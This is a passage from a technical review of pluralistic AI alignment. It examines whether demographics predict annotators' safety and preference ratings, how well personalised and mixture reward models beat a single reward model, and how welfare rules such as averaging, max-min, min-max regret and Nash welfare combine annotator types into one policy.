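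These figures could understate the role of groups, because $u_i$ records only a rater's overall strictness. A group that is stricter than others about insults to religion but more lenient about swearing might show no difference. The figures could also overstate the role of groups, because cultural zones had by far their largest effect, 18%, in a dataset where raters from each culture judged different images, and the images may account for some of that effect.

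Traits may also matter mainly in combination. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 DICES raters and found no clear effect of race alone. But East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men to do so. By one measure, the predictors in their model explain almost 30% of the variation in ratings. This is consistent with the smaller figures above because the predictors include the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect, and the phases used partly different conversations.

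Group differences that explain only a small share of the variance can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean toward traditional or secular values and toward survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant probably considered it unsafe. About 13% of DICES conversations met this definition, as did 11% of the comments in D3, a dataset on offensive language. For example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found a D3 comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

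Chance probably accounts for some of these items. If two quadrants have five raters each, and 20% of people in each quadrant consider an item unsafe, the method will still flag it about 9% of the time. The DICES figure is more reliable because each conversation had 52 raters on average.

### Predicting the ratings of individuals

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn to predict people's ratings from their traits. They trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Some versions of the model received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an ID number.

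On new texts rated by annotators seen in training, traits improved the predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID made no further difference, as *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) had also found. Traits gave almost no benefit for annotators the model had never seen. The small gain on annotators seen in training came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits, which identified them as an ID number would. The model had learned how particular people rate but very little about how women or older people rate.

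The offensiveness ratings in this study came from 262 annotators. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had already found differences between groups in the same data. On a five-point scale, Hispanic annotators' ratings averaged 0.4 points below those of the reference group, and Black annotators' ratings averaged 0.2 points above. These average differences were measurable but too small to help much in predicting a new person's ratings.

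Unlike some other studies, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, by 10%. Adding survey answers raised the improvement to 22%, but adding annotator ID numbers to the demographics made the predictions worse. An ID helps only if the model is trained on enough ratings from each person, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

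On PRISM, the evidence that demographic traits predict preferences is weak. *SynthesizeMe* asked language models to predict participants' choices with and without a description of their demographics. The description raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for the smallest model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for the middle one, but it did not improve accuracy for the largest.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back after two years to compare chatbots without knowing which was which. A chatbot with a personal vector learned from each participant's old ratings scored 65 out of 100 on average. An ordinary chatbot scored 59, and one given the participant's demographics scored 52. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture tastes that don't align with demographic categories. But the chatbots given personal information in their prompts wrote shorter answers,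 which accounted for much of their disadvantage. Comparing the vectors with participants' traits would be a more direct test.

### Clustering first and comparing traits afterwards

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for groups without using demographics. A language model read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model learned to predict people's other ratings from these profiles. In four of the five datasets with demographic information, profiles predicted the ratings of new people better than all the recorded demographic traits together. The comparison gives profiles an advantage because they summarise the person's own ratings on the same task.

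To form clusters, Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles and searched for a small set that would predict ratings well if each person used the best-fitting profile in the set. This is a form of hard assignment, with written descriptions in place of reward functions. Two datasets gave opposite results:

- OpinionQA contains about 10,000 Americans' answers to a survey on political and social questions. One cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and another mostly of liberals.
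- In DICES, four clusters cut almost evenly across every demographic group. Even two clusters predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. They differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated.

The subject of the ratings probably explains the contrast. Political questions divide people along political lines, while general tolerance for offensive language can vary within any group. That tolerance may also reflect how strictly someone interprets the word "unsafe", in which case the DICES clusters would not be value groups either. The PRISM clusters included people who liked simple answers and people who liked nuanced, comprehensive ones, much as in the running example, but PRISM had too few ratings for firm conclusions.

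Clusters can also differ clearly in their average traits without matching any group. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) divided 206 people into two clusters by their taste in films. The 124 people in the first cluster had an average age of 32.1, and about 30% were women. The 82 in the second had an average age of 26.0, and about 12% were women. Most of the women were in the first cluster, but so were about 55% of the men, so knowing someone's gender would not change the best guess about their cluster.

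Some differences follow roles or experience rather than standard demographics. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) clustered 57 annotators by their answers to a morality questionnaire. The clusters were similar in gender and generation but differed in the annotators' roles as stakeholders. This evidence is tentative because the smaller cluster had only 16 people.

### Simulated people with built-in groups

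Many tests of type-based methods use simulated people, which can make types look much more like familiar groups than they are. In a test of EM-DPO, for example, national poll answers determine the users' preferences. If each simulated user draws answers at random from their country's poll results, users from the same country differ only by chance, and country explains all of the lasting differences between users. Recovering the countries is then a useful test of the algorithm, but it isn't evidence that real people group by country.

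Persona profiles cause a similar problem. A language model that plays a 70-year-old may rely heavily on age because the profile contains little other information. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) found that an extra ten years of age cut the odds of belonging to one class, relative to a reference class, by about 85%. Such a steep relationship may reflect the model that wrote the personas more than it reflects people.

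Kirk and colleagues compared real participants with simulated ones by having GPT-4o play each returning participant, using that person's demographics and written statements about their values and preferences. The simulated participants repeated details from their profiles much more than the real ones did, and their conversations were more alike. After holding their own conversations, the simulated participants chose their real counterparts' favourite chatbot only 32% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

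Simulations may also group the wrong people together. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) clustered real survey respondents and their simulated counterparts separately, then compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. On one set of questions, the ARI was often 0.4 to 0.6 among men and among women. On another set, it was close to zero within most age groups.

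In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for each user and tested whether it predicted that user's choices better than a reward learned from someone else. The user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate when the differences between users were planted, but its advantage was about zero on the real preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment. The method did recover an artificial preference added to PRISM, so there was enough data to detect a strong signal, though it may have missed weaker ones. *Drift* (2025) notes that the profile determines the ratings in data that researchers generate from personas, whereas PRISM participants' profiles may not match the tastes they rate by.

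### Naming, protecting and assigning types

These findings affect how developers can name types. "Conservative" would be a fair name for one of the OpinionQA clusters. But calling the first film cluster the women's type would be misleading, because 70% of its members are men, even though it contains almost 80% of the women. Wu and Bodhwani argue that using traits to define and check a population is more defensible than using them to assume that a group has one viewpoint. A name based on what the type's reward favours, such as "prefers short answers", avoids that assumption.

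Protecting inferred types may not protect recognised minorities. A policy that protects the worst-off type can help people with unusual tastes whom no demographic category would identify, but it may miss a minority whose members disagree with others on only a few important subjects. Most Black raters objected to the lynching conversation, but a single conversation among hundreds would barely affect which type a rater joined. Types based on general tolerance would split these raters up and hide their shared objection. A developer who wants to protect a particular minority therefore needs to record who belongs to it and check how the policy serves them. Sorensen and colleagues likewise consider demographics important for checking fairness, even where they are poor predictors of ratings.

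Traits could also help to assign people to types, as they do in some latent class models in economics. They help little if they are only weakly related to the types. In the running example, 30% of people are type B. If 40% of a certain age group are type B, knowing that someone belongs to it raises the log-odds of type B by 0.44, while one pick of a short answer raises them by 2. Age then provides less than a quarter as much evidence as one comparison and helps mainly before the person has made any choices. If 95% of a group were type B, membership would provide almost as much evidence as two comparisons. Political ideology might be that informative for political questions.

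Some users would object to this use of their traits. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of personalisation at an average of 74 out of 100 when it was based on preferences they had actively expressed, and 52 when it inferred preferences passively from sources such as demographics or chat history. Sorensen and colleagues add that people can choose their values but not their country of birth, which may make values a fairer basis for representing them. Users could also read and correct a written value profile.

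Leaving traits out of the model does not fully protect privacy. If types closely match political camps, as they did in OpinionQA, a developer who assigns someone to a type also infers that person's politics without asking.

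## Measured gains over a single reward model

Some researchers report that types or latent vectors improve predictions of annotators' choices by 25 percentage points or more. Others have tested the same methods and found no improvement. Much of this difference comes from how the tests were designed.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should start from the same base language model and train on the same comparisons. Otherwise a gain may come from a larger network or more data.

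The test should include new comparisons from people in the training data, to check whether the model has learned their tastes. It should also include comparisons from people the model has never seen, to check whether it can infer a person's taste from a few choices.

Researchers must also assign test users to types without looking at the choices they want to predict. Suppose a mixture has two exactly opposite rewards, and a researcher matches each test comparison to whichever reward better predicts the choice. One of the two always predicts it correctly, so accuracy is 100% even if people chose by flipping coins. Using a known group's test data to pick the best policy for that group is a milder version of the same mistake.

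Finally, the test data should contain as much disagreement as the data the model will meet in use. Suppose two types disagree on a share $d$ of all pairs, and the smaller type makes up a share $q$ of the population. If everyone chooses consistently, a perfectly fitted single reward errs only when the smaller type judges a disputed pair. Knowing everyone's type therefore raises accuracy by

$$d \times q.$$

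With two equal types that disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the largest possible gain is 5 points. It rises to 50 points if the researchers first delete every pair on which the types agree. This filtering is a reasonable way to test whether a method can separate tastes, but it greatly exaggerates the benefit to ordinary users.

### VPL and the choice of pairs

Poddar and colleagues report that VPL, which infers a latent vector from a few of a user's choices, outperforms earlier methods by 10–25%. The table shows VPL's accuracy with GPT-2 as the base model. In the Pets data, two simulated annotator types agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two.

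| Data | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

VPL predicts every choice in both versions of the Pets data. It leads a single reward model by 37 points when the test includes only pairs on which annotator types disagree, but by only 5 when it also includes pairs on which everyone agrees. The UltraFeedback data are closer to the first version because they also leave out pairs on which all types agreed. With the larger model Llama 2, the lead on two types was 29 points, though this comes from a single training run.

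VPL's task was also easier than it would be in an ordinary chatbot, because the comparisons used to infer a user's taste came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The encoder could learn in advance what each answer in the pool indicates about a user, whereas comparisons from a real conversation would be new to it. Poddar and colleagues compare the setup to a survey in which each user answers two to eight questions from a known set, and they suggest relaxing this restriction in future work.

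In a control test on data where everyone had the same taste, VPL matched the single reward model, so its extra flexibility did no harm there.

Kim and Kim repeated the comparison with newer base models and added SPL, their remedy for posterior collapse. Their data seem to include many pairs on which annotators agree.

| Data and model size | Single reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
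| Two types, 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

VPL no longer outperforms a single reward model, while SPL gains about 1 point with two annotator types and nearly 5 with four, and takes less than 2% more training time than VPL. This is fairly good evidence that a working encoder can help, since all the methods used the same base models and Kim and Kim averaged the results over three runs. But the users were still simulated, and each judged strictly by a single criterion, such as honesty.

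The base model can matter as much as the method. On Kim and Kim's version of Pets, VPL scored 99.7% with the smaller Llama model and only 75.3% with the larger one.

### Four countries' poll answers

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO, which fits one policy to each annotator type, on groups that differ in many opinions at once. They simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each user, they sampled answers to 32 poll questions from the national results and treated a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected answer. The 1,500 training users supplied 48,000 comparisons, and another 400 users were kept for testing.

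| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate policies for true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Weighted by each country's share of users, EM-DPO's accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than the single policy's. Even training on the true countries adds only 0.9 points, so a better clustering algorithm would have added little. Britain, the smallest group, gained more than the average, with accuracy rising by 2.9 points.

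Two features of the test favour EM-DPO. As in their personality test, Chidambaram and colleagues scored each group with whichever policy best suited its evaluation data. The test questions were also rewordings of training questions, so the test gives little evidence of how the policies would handle new subjects. The rewordings would have helped the single policy too.

EM-DPO looks better on reward margin, which is the average gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Its margin was 0.85 for Britain, against 0.61 for the single policy, and 1.62 for Pakistan, against 1.19. But doubling every reward would double the margin without changing which answer ranks higher. EM-DPO's margins even exceeded those of the policies trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that EM-DPO found structure within the countries, but the simulation contains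 none, because users from one country differ only by chance. Repeated rounds of training probably made the policies more confident instead.

### Mixtures under a common test

MiCRo and PAL did well in their developers' tests. Shen and colleagues report that MiCRo's reward heads, trained on 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR, beat the alternatives on benchmarks that rate answers on several attributes. With written context, MiCRo matched methods that used much more supervision. But both tests were favourable, because MiCRo's scores came from the best head for each attribute, which a chatbot could not pick unless the attribute was identified, and PAL's test used preferences based on length, which is easy to detect.

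Li and colleagues compared their method, MoPLEx, with single models and three earlier mixtures, all on the same 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly. LiPO, in the second row, extends DPO to learn from whole rankings.

| Method | Types | UltraFeedback, 4 criteria | PERSONA, 12 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One | 58.2% | 57.7% |
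| LiPO | One | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | Several | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | Several | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | Several | 75.0% | 76.4% |

On PERSONA, all three earlier mixtures did worse than plain DPO, and two of them did no better than guessing. The training set had only 1,905 comparisons. Splitting them evenly among twelve profiles would leave about 159 for each reward, while DPO could use all of them to learn what the profiles had in common. The test set had only 258 comparisons, so chance alone could move any of these scores by about 6 points.

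On UltraFeedback, the earlier mixtures and DPO had similar scores, and their order is uncertain. A simple average of the scores on the four criteria puts DPO (60.4%) ahead of MaxMin-RLHF (57.6%), the reverse of their order in the table.

MoPLEx's lead is large, but part of it may come from the way Li and colleagues scored the mixtures. They assigned each test ranking to the component with the highest responsibility for it, then used that component to predict the same ranking. Responsibility depends on the ranking, so the choice of component already uses the answer. This can raise scores a great deal. Suppose a mixture consisted of four random orderings of the four answers, and a researcher used whichever came closest to each test ranking. By my calculation, the mixture would order 75% of pairs correctly, as many as MoPLEx did.

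The comparison is not exact because MoPLEx picks components by probability, not closeness. It identified the right criterion for 71% of rankings, so its components do reflect the criteria. The earlier mixtures had the same scoring advantage but gained little from it, probably because their components were nearly identical. Still, the 75% figure does not estimate how well MoPLEx would predict a new ranking.

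Li and colleagues also removed one part of MoPLEx at a time on UltraFeedback:

| Version | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Exact scores in place of the fast approximation | 75.6% |
| Pairs in place of whole rankings | 71.6% |
| No generated answers | 70.7% |
| One type | 65.5% |

The version with one type already beats DPO by 7 points, so a good part of MoPLEx's lead does not come from modeling types. Whole rankings and generated answers also help a single reward. The mixture adds another 9.5 points, but the scoring inflates this gain. The full method also did slightly worse than DPO on truthfulness, at 70.5% compared with 72.2%.

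### A few types against one reward per person

Kim and colleagues compared PREC, the clustering method for robots, with another alternative to a single reward, fitting a separate reward to each user. They used 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 clips of movement for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. They measured how well the trained policies satisfied the users' true preferences, rather than how well the rewards predicted choices.

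With accurate labels, PREC with three or five types gave the best results on all four robots, both for the average user and for the worst-off 30%. It beat a pooled reward, a separate reward for each user and an adapted version of VPL. It also beat a single-reward method designed for inconsistent feedback, which tended to do better than ordinary pooling. These results largely held when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

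Kim and colleagues explain that the pooled reward had to fit conflicting labels, while the individual rewards had too few labels to learn from. They expect individual models to become more competitive as each user supplies more data. The policies served the same users who had labelled the training clips, so the experiment does not show how well PREC would assign a new user to a type.

### Tests on real users

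*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* compares several methods on real people's choices. Its data come from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The researchers kept users with at least five comparisons, then used language models to select prompts where personal taste might matter and pairs on which automated judges disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. The researchers reserved about half of the PRISM users and two-thirds of the Chatbot Arena users for testing.

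The table shows accuracy for base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a transformer to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones. The personas in the second row are short descriptions of each user's tastes, which a language model inferred from that user's choices.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
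| Single reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Single reward model with personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |

The single reward model beat every latent-variable method, by 3 to 10 points on PRISM and by 8 to 15 on Chatbot Arena. But it had far more training data, because it used the full, unfiltered datasets, with about 43,500 comparisons from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena. The other methods needed users with enough history. Judging by the number of training users, that left them roughly 6,500 comparisons from PRISM and only a few hundred from Chatbot Arena. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether VPL or PAL would beat a single reward model trained on the same data.

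Developers often have many comparisons from people who made only one or two each, which is a difficulty for models that infer annotator types. A single reward model can use all of these comparisons. One way to combine the advantages of both approaches would be to fit a shared reward to all the comparisons and learn only each person's deviations from it.

The second row comes close to testing this idea, since both versions of the single reward use the same base model and the same comparisons. Adding personas lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points in these four tests. With a 70-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM. All these changes are well within the margins of error, which are about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 2 for PRISM.

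Personal information helped more when the model had no reward training. *SynthesizeMe* also prompted language models to predict choices directly. Adding examples of the user's past choices to the prompt raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM and from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena, where each further example added about 0.8 points. These examples may partly teach the model what people in general like about chatbot answers, which a trained reward model has already learned. Giving the model another user's examples would separate this general effect from the personal one.

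The tests on real people by Shashidhar and colleagues and by Eldagla and colleagues also found gains of about a point or less.

### Noise and short histories

Unlike most simulated users, real users contradict themselves. In the UltraFeedback simulations, a user who judges by honesty always picks the answer with the higher honesty score, so a perfect model could predict every choice. With real users, inconsistency limits any model's accuracy to about 80%, according to the earlier estimate from ten participants who made the same choice 68% of the time when asked again.

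That estimate assumed that people are equally consistent on every pair. Without this assumption, if $R$ is the rate at which people repeat their choices and their judgments are independent, the best possible accuracy $C$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$R \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling for those participants could be as low as 68% if they always repeat some choices and choose at random on the rest. It could be even lower if they remembered some of their first answers.

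Noise also shrinks the gain from knowing people's types. If everyone picks the answer they favour with probability $p$, the gain becomes

$$d \times q \times (2p-1).$$

In the running example, the types disagree on every pair, the smaller type has 30% of the population and $p$ is 0.88, which gives the 23-point gain found at the start. In a milder case, two types of equal size disagree on 20% of pairs and $p$ is 0.8. A single reward then predicts 74% of choices, and knowing everyone's type raises this to 80%.

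However, developers have to infer each user's type, and if the types disagree on only a fifth of pairs, most of a user's comparisons provide no evidence of that user's type. The table shows the expected gain in this milder case, assuming the model has learned both rewards perfectly.

| Comparisons from each user | Gain over a single reward |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3.0 points |
| 22 | 4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 6.0 points |

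The first two rows match the typical histories in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A user with seven comparisons has judged only one or two disputed pairs on average, and about a fifth of such users have judged none. Errors in the learned rewards would reduce the gains further, especially for a mixture that must divide a small dataset among its types.

A 3-point gain would be hard to detect among the 89 Chatbot Arena test users. The PRISM data should be large enough to reveal a gain of nearly 5 points, but the gain from adding personas was nowhere near that large. Either these users disagree less consistently than the example assumes, or the personas don't reflect their disagreements.

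## Combining the types in one policy

A developer who has learned a reward for each annotator type may still want one policy for everybody. If annotators of different types prefer different answers, that policy will score lower on some types' rewards than a policy trained for those types alone. A welfare function combines the rewards of all the types into a single score for a policy. By choosing the welfare function, the developer decides which types should lose out and by how much.

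### Four welfare functions

Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the average reward that type $k$ gets from policy $\pi$, and let $\eta_k$ be the type's share of the population. The usual welfare function is the weighted average, $\sum_k \eta_k V_k(\pi)$. The main argument for it is Harsanyi's theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* states in terms of gambles. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. If society's preferences also treat everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. A developer who averages Bradley-Terry rewards assumes that they agree with these utilities, even though the rewards describe how consistently people choose and the utilities describe which gambles people would accept.

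The max-min rule maximises the reward of the worst-off type, $\min_k V_k(\pi)$. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian principle in Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The rule does not weight types by their share of the population, so a type with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 95%.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret,

$$\max_k \big[V_k(\pi_k^*) - V_k(\pi)\big],$$

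where $\pi_k^*$ is the policy that suits type $k$ best. A type that dislikes every available answer can dominate a max-min policy even though no policy would help it much. Regret counts only what the type loses by not having its own policy.

Nash welfare is the product of the types' rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Nash welfare favours an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the other half, although the averages are equal. With two types, the products are 4 and 3. Unlike max-min, Nash welfare lets a large gain for one type outweigh a small loss for a worse-off one. With two types, the product rises if one type's reward doubles and the other's falls by less than half.

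If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two halves' opposite preferences cancel, so the data can't show which of these two answers an egalitarian rule should favour. Egalitarian rules therefore need data from which the types can be recovered.

The sum of rewards, max-min and Nash welfare rules often favour the same outcome in practice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of two-player scenarios for language models, reports that they do so in 90% of cases. All the exceptions come from the game of Chicken, in which one player can gain by making the other back down.

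### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the policy must always give the same one. Type A makes up 70% of the population and type B makes up 30%.

| Answer | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Weighted average | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Balanced | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Short | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

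The average selects the detailed answer, and max-min selects the balanced one. Min-max regret also selects the detailed answer, because type B loses only 2 units with it, while type A loses 5 with the balanced answer. The two answers tie on Nash welfare.

The comparisons can't rule out adding 10 to all of type B's rewards, because they leave a constant undetermined for each type on each prompt. This change makes type A the worse-off type for the detailed answer. Max-min then switches to that answer, although the regrets stay the same.

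Multiplying type B's original rewards by 4 raises its regret from the detailed answer to 8 units, so the min-max regret choice changes to the balanced answer. Comparisons can't rule out this rescaling either, because Bradley-Terry rewards are in units of noise. If type B annotators were in a hurry and chose four times as noisily as the noise level set in the model, their true rewards would be four times the fitted ones.

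| Rule | Original rewards | 10 added to type B's | Type B's multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| Max-min | Balanced | Detailed | Balanced |
| Min-max regret | Detailed | Detailed | Balanced |
| Nash welfare | Tie | Detailed | Tie |

The same answer has the highest average reward in all three columns, but the short answer would have the highest if type B's rewards were more than 10.5 times as large.

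Nash welfare is the only one of the four that never depends on a type's scale, since multiplying one type's rewards by a constant multiplies every product by the same number. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) recommends choosing a welfare function based on how comparable people's payoffs are, and demonstrates this advantage of Nash welfare in a game. But Nash welfare needs a zero point, and *GT-HarmBench* uses each player's lowest payoff. In the worked example, this gives type A gains of 9, 4 and 0 and type B gains of 0, 1 and 2, so the balanced answer wins. With this zero point, adding an answer that nobody wants can change the result. If the list also included gibberish worth −10 to both types, the products would be 220, 180 and 143, and the detailed answer would win.

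### Putting the types on one scale

Researchers often normalise each type's rewards before combining them. The table shows the lower of the two types' rewards for each answer after several adjustments. Max-min favours the answer with the highest number in the row.

| Adjustment to each type's rewards | Detailed | Balanced | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Subtract the lowest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
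| Subtract the highest | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | −1.22 | −0.09 | −1.18 |

All three adjustments remove the unknown constants, but they lead to different results. Subtracting the highest reward turns max-min into min-max regret. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, but it assumes that all types care equally about the differences between answers, so a type that hardly cares would count as much as one that cares a great deal. Testing this assumption requires outside information, such as what people would pay for a better answer.

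Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a different adjustment:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

They describe the subtraction as a projection onto a shared scale. The subtracted term is the highest score type $k$ could get on the prompt from any policy, counting the KL penalty. Max-min with these rewards is therefore min-max regret with the penalty included. The subtraction solves the problem of the constants, but the result still changes when one type's rewards are multiplied by 4.

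Voting avoids comparing reward sizes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a "jury" of personal reward models. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding a near-copy doesn't change the outcome under this rule. In the worked example, a representative jury would elect the detailed answer however each juror's rewards were shifted or scaled.

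Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so a jury can choose an answer that mildly pleases a majority and badly offends a minority. Fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons can lead to the same result.

### The case for the average reward

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues argue that the average of the types' rewards is the natural choice for a single policy. They consider rules that score an answer from each type's reward for it. Comparisons leave an additive constant in each type's rewards undetermined, so they require that changing these constants never change the ranking of answers. The order of two answers can then depend only on the difference between their rewards for each type. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, the rule must rank answers by a weighted sum of the types' rewards, which excludes max-min and Nash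 welfare. Counting everyone equally then gives the average.

The theorem doesn't rule out min-max regret, because regret also depends on the reward of each type's best answer. Errors of scale can still distort the average, because the theorem assumes that the size of each type's reward gaps is known. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

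### Training directly on the average

Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward, so developers need some information about who made which choices. Shirali and colleagues first ask how little would help. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap for type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. The population's win rate is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

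Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term. Calculating the second requires the variance between types, which developers can estimate if they have at least two comparisons from each person. They train a separate model to predict how often one person makes a given pair of choices, then use its predictions to calculate the variance.

This correction is only approximate. In the running example, the gaps are 2 for 70% of annotators and −2 for the rest, and the detailed answer wins 65% of the time. The first term alone predicts 69%, and adding the second lowers this to 55%, which is less accurate. The approximation works better when types are closer together. In a simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

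With much richer data, an exact method exists. Suppose that one annotator of every type judges every pair, and that the types are equally common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Among the pairs on which all types agree, the odds that they all chose the first answer are therefore

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

With two types whose gaps are 2 and −1, both choose the first answer 23.7% of the time and both choose the second 8.7% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, or $e^1$, and the exponent is the sum of the gaps. Developers can therefore recover the best policy for the average reward by running DPO on the unanimous pairs, with a loss that multiplies the policy's implied gap by the number of types.

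But this discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is 68% of the data in this example. If there were ten types, each indifferent between the two answers, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods, which train a policy without a reward model, cannot avoid this loss of data. With more than three types, any consistent loss function, meaning one that finds the best policy given unlimited data, must ignore every pair with disagreement and therefore cannot be sample-efficient. The proof assumes that the loss function depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy.

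Their simulation of tastes in text length, described earlier for reward models, avoided this drawback by drawing new labels for each pair until all the types agreed, which isn't possible with real annotators. For policies, this method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% under ordinary DPO to 71.7%.

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method for developers who can learn each type's reward. The developers average these rewards, use the average to relabel the comparisons, and then run ordinary DPO. This uses all the data, but it brings back the work of modelling types.

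### Training for the worst-off type

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, first learns a reward for each type by hard assignment. It then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate how well the current policy serves each type and find the worst-off one.
2. Update the policy toward that type's reward, minus the KL penalty, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

As one type's score rises, another may become the worst-off, and the next update then targets that type. Wang and colleagues explain that this resembles averaging because, by a standard minimax theorem, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the types' rewards. The weights depend on where the types conflict rather than on their shares of the population, and a type that already does well can get a weight of zero.

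Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of simulated groups with different instructions. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the model before this training, and the table shows the win rates. Each ratio is of the first group to the second in the single reward's training data.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
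| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |
| Elementary school | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
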